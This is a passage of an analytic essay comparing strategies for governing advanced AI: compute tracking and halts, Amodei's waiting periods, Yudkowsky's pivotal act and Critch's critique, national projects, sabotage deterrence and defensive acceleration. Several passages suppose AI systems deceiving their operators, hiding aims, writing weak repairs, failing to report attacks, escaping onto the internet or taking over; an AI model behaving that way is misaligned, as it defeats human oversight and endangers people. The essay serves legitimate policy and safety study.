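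*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, says governments would track 98.5% of chips, using technology that would take one to two years to develop. The remaining 1.5% could matter because, for every million H100-equivalents in the world, 15,000 would be untracked, and one group that held them all could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 19 hours.

Unlike MIRI's agreement, which would ban the sharing of dangerous methods, Plan A would make all AI research public. Governments could then see what every company was doing, and dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders. But a secret project could read the same research, so the plan depends heavily on finding hidden chips.

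This openness helps answer the objection that a halt would protect today's leading companies. Under MIRI's agreement, those companies could keep selling models trained above the limit, while newcomers could not legally train anything similar and could only buy access or use existing open-weight models.

Both plans would also delay some of AI's benefits. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. MIRI's agreement would allow medical AI and existing models, but a halt lasting decades would probably still delay some cures.

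How long a halt could last and still save lives on balance depends heavily on the size of the risk from AI. As a rough calculation, about 60 million people die each year, and a 10% chance that everyone dies amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, or 13 years' worth. Suppose a halt removed that whole risk, but AI would otherwise have prevented every death from the first day. The halt would then save lives on balance if it lasted less than 13 years. If AI would have prevented only a quarter of deaths, the limit would be about 53 years. Both limits would be shorter if the risk were smaller, and much longer if the calculation included future generations as well as people alive today.

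Plan A would give up less. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, say the economy would still roughly double every year. This forecast assumes AI far more capable than today's, and the growth would be many times faster than any in the world economy's history.

### Slowing down under national law

Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, and fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. That is a strong objection to a halt by the United States alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that China also joined, provided inspectors could detect Chinese cheating. He believes companies can build powerful AI safely, while Scher and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, and this is their main disagreement.

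Amodei proposes an American law instead. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it would apply only to frontier companies, and regulators could block a model's training, release or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that a company could cross only if its safety measures had improved to match. Amodei doesn't suggest figures for these thresholds.

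Le Pogam repeats the criticism that such rules would favour the leading companies. Exempting smaller companies would partly address this, but a newcomer would face the same rules once it reached the frontier.

The AI Futures Project would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research and development. Lifland doubts that regulators can avoid disputed judgements about whether a model is safe enough, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. A compute cap would not require those judgements, but it would slow careful and careless companies alike. Regulators would also have to distinguish compute used for research from compute used to serve customers, since the same chips can do both.

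Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Safety work would be exempt, and the agency could extend the wait. A company that finished a model in March would have to keep using its previous one for capability research until May or June.

Lifland's group estimates that this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The group assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

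Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI progress to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The total delay is longer than 60 days because there is a wait for each successive model. But research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so each wait delays progress by much less than 60 days. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time.

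Under the same model, Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver has to stop.

A longer wait would gain more time, but it would be hard to include in a treaty because neither satellites nor a chip register can show which model a company's researchers are using. Embedded evaluators could check this inside American companies, but the United States could not rely on China to keep the same rule unless China admitted similar observers.

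## Could one actor stop all the others?

If Alder's restraint would only delay a dangerous system and governments can't agree on a halt, the only option left for someone who accepts the many-developers argument is for Alder, or a government acting through it, to prevent everyone else from building such a system. Yudkowsky reached this conclusion about AI developers in 2022, and others have proposed versions led by states.

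### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

In its broadest sense, a pivotal act is any single step that greatly improves humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI, even if it doesn't stop anyone from building it. Using an AI to run copies of fifty human researchers at 10,000 times normal speed would count, because each copy could do nearly 200 years of safety work in a week. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses the term only for an act that stops everyone else from building a catastrophic AI.

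His example is "burn all GPUs". He doesn't advocate this, and says it is slightly more powerful than the act would need to be. Every act he knew of that might work was politically unthinkable, so he chose one he could discuss without having to defend it as a plan. The effect would also have to last. Destroying the world's chip factories once would not be enough, because people could rebuild them within a generation, and by then better methods might let them build dangerous AI with older chips.

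Yudkowsky argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous couldn't stop all the other developers. People can't stop them today, because those developers don't want to stop and are about as powerful as anyone who might try to make them. An AI that could stop them would therefore have to do things that people can't work out for themselves, and an AI that capable could also do enormous harm if it had the wrong goals. Developers could safely use a weaker model to improve public debate, for instance, but that wouldn't stop their rivals.

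The plan therefore depends on solving alignment first. Alder would have to trust an AI capable enough that a fault could kill everyone, and tests on weaker systems might not reveal that fault. It couldn't practise the act either, since others would notice a failed attempt. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that carried out the act with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, but he thought developers were not on course to achieve even that.

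The weakest step is the claim that no safe and sufficient act exists. People have looked for one without success, which is evidence for the claim but not proof. The argument also assumes that other people's attitudes stay much the same. If a fairly weak AI produced convincing evidence of danger, governments might stop the other developers themselves.

### Critch's objections

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that a safe first system would not be enough if the world let other projects continue. But he denies that the first developer should therefore use its AI to destroy everyone else's hardware. He argues that before a company builds AGI, it will probably develop other surprising AI abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help to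 regulate the technology.

Critch also argues that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone attempts it. Suppose Alder's staff intend to disable Birch's computers as soon as their AI is good enough. Some of them will change jobs, so Birch will probably hear about the plan. Birch will then have reason to fear for its property, and perhaps its employees' safety, and will try harder to finish first. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, this would increase enmity, which makes a disaster more likely.

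The plan could also distort Alder's own judgement. Alder would need to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and Critch expects these people to cooperate badly with outsiders and distrust colleagues who had doubts. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defence. They might then act rashly on the advice of a system that was deceiving them.

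Critch thinks humanity should develop some means of disabling hardware for emergencies, such as an AI that has escaped onto the internet or a country that is building AGI recklessly. But he objects to AI companies planning to build and use these tools themselves.

### Many institutions instead of one

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests that several states and companies could together make a change as large as a pivotal act. He calls this a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet combined with a network of devices that could shut down equipment running rogue AI. One company might design the devices, and each government could install them in its own territory. Critch expects this to alarm people less than one laboratory imposing the whole system, though he doesn't predict that humanity will coordinate well enough to do it.

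Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the system, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. These are good questions about the immune system, but it still matters who acts. Governments enforcing published rules would still use coercion, but they would give developers less reason to race than a company secretly planning to destroy its rivals' chips would.

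Other commenters thought the main disagreement was over whether anyone could persuade governments. Saying that shutting down reckless projects is the United Nations' job is little use if nobody can make the United Nations care. One commenter said that a plan with more political support needs less powerful technology. A pivotal act by one laboratory would need an extraordinary AI and almost no political support, while a worldwide halt would need nearly every government's support but no advanced AI.

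*Pivotal acts means something specific* makes the related criticism that people who look for a pivotal act replace a messy problem with a tidier but harder one.

The events of 2026 partly support Critch. Mythos prompted the White House's approval system for frontier models, and the Hugging Face breach prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, so demonstrations of danger can get politicians to act quickly. But they have not yet persuaded any government to stop frontier development, which would be necessary to prevent every other developer from building.

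### A national project

A government might seem better placed than a company to stop everyone else, because it has money, legal authority and an army. Barnett and Scher describe a "US National Project" in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to take control of AI development worldwide. They base the scenario on writing by Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, though they warn that they may have misrepresented other people's positions. They see two advantages: one authority could apply safeguards to all the work, and fewer dangerous models would reach terrorists.

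The United States would start with a lead of only months, so it would need a way to turn that lead into lasting control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes one possible way, "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.) A project might run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a project that began six months before its rival would make five years' worth of progress in those six months.

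Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage, since the two countries are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion could quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. How much the lead would grow depends on how much AI speeds up progress. In November 2026, METR found that AI was nearly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. At that rate, a six-month lead would be worth only about a year of progress at the pace without AI.

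Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for the project. It would have to:

- keep its lead over other countries
- keep dangerous AI away from terrorists
- avoid war
- overcome any limits on hardware or software
- keep its AI under control
- turn better AI into a decisive advantage
- prevent anyone from using the project to seize power at home

If the project had a 90% chance of meeting each of the seven challenges, and the results were independent, its chance of meeting them all would be 48%. At 80% each, it would be 21%. The challenges are connected, so these figures only show how quickly moderate risks add up.

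Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose such a project, which a US congressional advisory commission had recommended on the model of the Manhattan Project. They argue that China could easily see a giant computing site by satellite and would not wait passively for the United States to dominate China or lose control of its own AI. They add that many of the best researchers are Chinese nationals, so the project would be hard to staff without them.

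Their more basic objection is that losing control is "highly likely and the default" in a full-speed recursion. If they are right, the process that could give the United States a decisive lead is also the one most likely to end in disaster. Like a pivotal act by a company, a national project needs a very powerful and trustworthy AI. Nobody yet knows how to build one, and more money and better security would not solve that problem.

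Competition could also make officials accept more risk. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that leaders in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more, which is over 30,000 times as high. If the project then found its AI unsafe, it would have to stop after giving its rivals a strong reason to hurry.

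### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the followers restrain the leader instead. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tried to dominate the others with AI would expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeded. Its rivals would begin with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, military strikes on datacenters. States could do this with the spies, hackers and missiles they already have, without needing a trustworthy superintelligence.

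The name deliberately resembles mutual assured destruction, in which the threat of retaliation discourages a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, rivals would instead sabotage a project before it succeeded, so the threat could work even if nobody could prove who did it.

Hendrycks and colleagues think major powers are already close to this situation, but that it must be carefully maintained. They want states to make clear what would provoke them and to build unfortified datacenters far from cities. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. They also want tighter control of AI chips, because threats against governments do little to restrain terrorists. The standoff is meant to delay superintelligence while states work out better ways to check on each other.

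A state can sabotage a dangerous project in time only if it knows about it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and datacenters is not enough, because a better method can produce a sudden advance. DeepSeek's R1, which used much less computing infrastructure than leading American models, surprised American officials in January 2025. Development may also be spread over many sites, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it.

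A false alarm could be as dangerous as a missed bid for dominance. Suppose only one of a rival's 20 large AI projects is such a bid, and spies classify each project correctly 90% of the time. On average, they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be wrong. Inspections could improve these odds, but Arnold notes that the AI inspectors Hendrycks and colleagues hope for don't exist yet. Another problem is that spies who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal its methods.

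Even a reliable threat might not deter a state from continuing. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, points out that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and reply that racing has other drawbacks, including the expense of protecting the project and the risk of a wider conflict.

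The size of those losses can determine whether a state races. Suppose success is worth 100 points and rivals would sabotage 90% of attempts. If a state would lose only the project, racing earns it 10 points on average and stopping earns nothing, so it races. Losing just over 11 extra points per attack would be enough to deter it. If rivals could stop only half of all attempts, the extra loss would have to exceed 100 points.

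**Escalation.** An attack on a datacenter could start a war, especially if it was based on poor intelligence. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to strike first and so considers striking sooner. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race to superintelligence itself, and that clear warnings and inspections would reduce it. Their argument is a fair defence of inspections but a weaker one of threatening sabotage, since governments could agree to inspections without such threats, although Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that they would.

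They suggest fully autonomous AI research as a line that no state should cross. David Abecassis objects that the process of AI improving AI might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. AI is also taking over research gradually, so a rival would struggle to tell when people had stopped playing an important part.

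Barnett and Scher think the standoff would last only while states could see and sabotage each other's projects. Security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies. Projects that need many thousands of chips are fairly exposed today, but they would be easier to hide if training took fewer chips. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* goes further and argues that the threats never settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone.

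Some RAND researchers want to reduce the pressure to strike first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want large projects to stay vulnerable. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war.

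### MIRI's turn to international agreement

Barnett and Scher compare the state-led strategies with a worldwide halt and with leaving development mostly to private companies. Their risk ratings are:

| Strategy | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
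| Threatened sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Mostly private development | High | High | Medium | Medium |

These are the judgements of two people who favour a halt, and the first row assumes that governments manage to establish one.

MIRI, where they work, was founded in 2000 and originally did technical research on making advanced AI safe, before it concentrated on governments. In March 2023, Yudkowsky publicly called for governments to track AI chips and ban large training runs everywhere. MIRI began shifting towards policy and public communication in mid-2023 and announced the change in early 2024.

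The change is less of a reversal than it may seem, because Yudkowsky's 2022 argument already allowed one exception, a worldwide stop to progress in hardware and software. MIRI now wants governments to bring about that stop. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI published its draft agreement the same year.

The new plan avoids the main weakness of a pivotal act, because inspectors can count chips without a superintelligence. But it needs far more political support. The draft also allows force as a last resort, which keeps some of the coercion that made pivotal acts frightening, though governments would use that force to enforce published rules.

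Barnett and Scher concede that a halt is "not a complete strategy". Researchers would still have to learn how to make powerful AI safe, but they might have decades to do it instead of the few months a leading company would have.

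## Could defensive AI make a worldwide halt unnecessary?

Halts, pivotal acts and threats of sabotage are all meant to keep other developers from building dangerous AI. Another proposal is to let them build it but make the world better able to withstand it. Birch would still finish its model in July, but the model could do less harm because people would already have secured their computers and prepared for new diseases. This challenges premise 4 of the many-developers argument, because a system's danger depends partly on what it can attack.

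*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected once a given AI capability has spread to a given extent. The researchers note that controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They recommend adaptation in addition to these controls, not as a replacement.

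### Defensive acceleration

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or "d/acc": speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack and don't give central authorities more power. In a revised version, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he matches defences to three ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, releasing a plague, and persuading people to trust it or distrust each other.

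AI safety researchers made the criticism Buterin found most compelling. They said his plan might work if strong AI were fifty years away, but superintelligence could arrive in about six, so someone also had to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin offered two responses.

He would first make people legally liable for the damage AI does. Those liable could include the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks while causing a catastrophe. A water company, for example, would then have a strong financial reason to secure its pumps.

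If liability weren't enough, he would support a "soft pause" that cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so nobody could exempt one country's army. Governments would build this mechanism in advance and use it only if AI systems showed signs of catastrophic danger.

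So even Buterin, the best-known advocate of defence, wants something close to an off switch for AI development. The switch would also lose its effect over time. If training methods kept improving 6x a year, developers would make up for even a 99% cut in compute in about 31 months. Buterin calls both measures temporary, because he expects that what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

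### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner (2025) proposes a similar plan in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, because any given AI ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, gets cheaper to reproduce over time. Governments would have to watch more and more people to keep such an ability from terrorists forever.

She compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that the real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were somewhat enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

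Toner would instead use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between an ability appearing in the most advanced models and becoming widely available. During the buffer, governments and companies know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. To lengthen it, she suggests that developers delay the spread of an ability, for example by waiting to publish a model's weights, and that researchers get better at predicting which abilities are coming.

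Suppose Alder's model shows a dangerous ability in January and an equally capable open-weight model appears in July. Defenders have a buffer of six months. If tests the previous October had shown that the ability was coming, they would have had nine months.

In 2025, Toner thought one buffer had already begun. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and she considered that a clear enough warning to start work. Open-weight developers are perhaps four to eight months behind, so most buffers may be too short for anything that requires building new factories or replacing old equipment.

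### Software

Defenders can change the software under attack. If a developer fixes a flaw before releasing a program, no attacker can use it. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) accepts that an attacker with sole access to a superhuman bug-finder would find plenty of flaws. But if everyone had such tools, developers would run them before each release, and critical software could become very hard to break.

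CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* (2026) quotes Buterin calling cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring", provided the industry changes how it writes software. He argues that an AI able to prove very hard theorems could also prove that a program is secure. Defining "secure" is difficult, because a definition can run to more than a thousand lines and still leave out something important. Buterin says about 90% of his wealth is in cryptocurrency, so he has a lot to lose if he is wrong, but he also has an interest in reassuring other investors.

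Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. When OpenAI had AI agents search its own research environments for flaws that autumn, it was using the kind of defence Buterin has in mind. But OpenAI controlled the systems it was repairing, and it had expert staff and good reason to hurry, all advantages that a small hospital lacks.

GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed that publishing a fix can put anyone who is slow to install it in more danger than before. AI may help developers find flaws faster, but this makes users safer only if they also install the fixes faster.

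Early access to a new model can give defenders a head start. While Anthropic restricted Mythos, selected users could have searched their own systems for flaws before most attackers had an equally good tool. Organisations without access had to rely on others to find and fix flaws in the software they shared. Outsiders may also gain access to a restricted model, as they reportedly did with Mythos.

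A developer can also leave the dangerous skill out of a model's training. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately omitted advanced offensive hacking from the training data for Kimi 3.1. Buterin supported this to give the world as much time as possible to check old code and verify new code. He also thinks restricting what a model can do is much less harmful than restricting who may use it, which could give people different levels of access depending on their nationality and credentials.

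Kimi K3 was already far behind the leading closed American models in this skill. In a British and American government evaluation that July, it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking, while they averaged 76.2%, according to iProUP. Moonshot's choice may keep the gap open a little longer. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and another company may include what Moonshot left out.

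### Biology

Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some weapons, especially biological ones, appear much easier to make than to defend against. An attacker may need only one pathogen that spreads well, while defenders have to protect billions of people, whose bodies can't be updated like software.

Toner lists several measures that could make an attack harder or less deadly. Companies that make DNA to order could screen requests for dangerous sequences. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, monitor for new diseases, and prepare factories to produce vaccines quickly. They could also fund treatments that work against many pathogens, such as broad-spectrum antivirals. Doctors could use these against a new pathogen before anyone had studied it. She offers these measures as examples and says she isn't an expert in biosecurity.

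Buterin guesses that better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of four. He guesses that rapid tests could cut it by another factor of three if people who tested positive stayed at home, and that strengthening the immune system in the airways could cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Together, these measures could cut transmission by a factor of 18.

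He says a reduction of 10 to 20 times would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. This is true only near the top of his range. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. A tenfold reduction would leave that number between 1.2 and 1.8, so the disease would keep spreading. It would take an 18-fold reduction to bring the whole range down to one or fewer, at which point an outbreak would shrink or at least stop growing.

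The measures would also have to be used nearly everywhere. Suppose they cut transmission by a factor of 18 in some places and have no effect elsewhere. To stop a disease that each patient would otherwise pass to three people, they would have to cover the places where about 71% of transmission happens, or about 99% if each patient would otherwise infect 15 people. Installing that much equipment would take years, far longer than any likely adaptation buffer, so governments would need to start before they knew which pathogen to expect. Air filters suit this because they work against diseases nobody has identified.

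Buterin argues that an AI that already had a lot of power might not attack if there was a good chance that the attack would partly fail, though he doesn't claim that these measures would make a biological war safe. The risk of partial failure would be less likely to deter a terrorist group that wanted to kill as many people as possible and had little to lose. Buterin says his argument doesn't cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules) or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he thinks people could find ways to defend against them.

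### Persuasion

An AI might also persuade people that they don't need defences. Buterin suggests giving each person an AI that runs on their own device, acts in their interests, and warns them about manipulation. A Taiwanese app already checks messages for suspicious links and rumours. Buterin admits that getting everyone to use such tools would be very hard, but thinks protecting politicians, officials and the staff of key companies may be enough at first.

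There is little reason yet to think a protective AI could defend a person against a highly persuasive AI. Spotting a fraudulent link is much easier than spotting a misleading argument made of true statements. The person would also have to trust the protective AI, which could itself manipulate them if it were faulty or someone had tampered with it.

### A defender that obeys the law

Suppose Alder has a safe and obedient AI, which warns that Birch's system is about to escape. Alder's AI could perhaps prevent this by breaking into Birch's computers, but that would be a crime. Alder's managers might also hesitate to allow such a drastic step based on a warning from a system they can't fully check. Birch's system might have escaped by the time they had consulted their lawyers.

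The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes worried in his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that a well-behaved AI, limited by the law and its owners' caution, may be unable to protect people from a reckless one.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* makes a related argument. If a defensive AI does what its owners want, and they have to obey the law, then in effect it does too. If it broke the law, the public might turn against it, and a more powerful AI would provoke a stronger reaction. In an extreme case, the AI might have to take over the world before it could act even slightly outside the law, which would turn the attempt to defend the world into a pivotal act.

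A hostile AI would have other advantages. In a comment on Byrnes's series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Max Ra quotes a passage saying that an out-of-control AI can steal resources, lie to people and institutions, and cause wars or pandemics. It also doesn't have to get many people with different aims to agree on a plan.

These arguments are strongest against defences that attack the dangerous system. Buterin prefers to protect potential targets ("armor the sheep") rather than attack the threat, and a company needs nobody's permission to fix its own software or filter its own air. Governments can also make some forceful defences legal. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act would let American officials order Birch to shut its system down. But the order would take time, and it would have no force if Birch were in another country.

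It is also unclear whether protective measures alone would be enough for long. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway* describes a future in which developers have made AI obedient but nobody has carried out a pivotal act, so more and more systems can improve themselves. Defenders would have to withstand the one with the worst owner. One participant in the discussion suggests that preventing any AI from taking over might be much easier than taking permanent control of the world. If so, defenders could aim for something well short of a pivotal act.

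### Who has the better AI?

Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. This is most plausible if the defenders have stronger systems than the attackers. Toner agrees that the newest models can help against attackers with older ones, but she considers this only one part of a defence, since even a very good model can't make a power company replace its old equipment.

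Buterin worries more about a leader that gets too far ahead. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes one group of AIs gaining enormous power and killing nearly everyone. Buterin objects that the scenario assumes everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest could put sensors and air filters in buildings.

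A long gap between the leader and its followers gives defenders more time if attackers have to wait for an open-weight model. But if the leader's own AI is the attacker, the same gap leaves everyone else with weaker tools to resist it. Buterin therefore wants advanced AI to be widely available, while Toner wants the most capable models to stay private for a while.

Buterin also lists conditions that his defences depend on. Local authorities must run their own physical security without being controlled by the attacking AI. That AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

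Defenders would be especially vulnerable if their own AI had the same fault as the attacker's. Tests have already found some of the same faults in models from different developers. A defensive AI with hidden aims could write weak repairs or fail to report an attack. People could check some of its work, such as a mathematical proof or an air filter, without trusting the AI, but its advice about whether another AI was dangerous would be harder to check.

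### When slowing down helps defenders

A slowdown can give defenders more time or less, depending on who slows down. In the table, Alder's model shows a dangerous hacking ability in January, and hospitals and power companies need 12 months from then to secure their systems. Without any slowdown, an open-weight model has the same ability by July.

| What changes | Ability first appears | Open-weight equivalent | Systems secure | Months exposed |
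|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | January | July | Next January | 6 |
| Only Alder slows down, by three months | April | July | Next April | 9 |
| Open-weight developers wait three more months to publish | January | October | Next January | 3 |
| All developers work at half speed from January | January | Next January | Next January | 0 |

If Alder slows down alone, defenders learn about the danger later but attackers get the ability as soon as they would have anyway, so systems are exposed for longer. This assumes that the open-weight developers don't copy Alder's model. If they do, Alder's delay may slow them down too. Defenders could also avoid some of this extra exposure by predicting the ability and starting work before any model has it.

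A worldwide halt in January could delay the open-weight equivalent until someone managed to train it within the legal limit. Defenders could use that time to secure their systems, which would reduce the harm if the halt eventually failed. Defence is therefore useful even to people who want a halt, since falling training costs or secret projects could end one early.

The table covers only people who misuse AI after it has spread. If Alder's own model escapes in January, there is no buffer, because the first system with the dangerous ability is also the attacker. Toner says her argument doesn't apply to losing control of AI. Societies have often adapted to criminals using new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people. She also doubts adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

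Buterin is enthusiastic about defence but still wants to slow down superintelligence. He thinks it would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. He thinks the least intrusive way to slow it down is probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Secure chips would help with defence and let inspectors verify such a treaty, so governments could develop them before deciding whether to slow down. He expects military projects to be the main source of danger and to push hard for an exemption, which he says the treaty must not allow.
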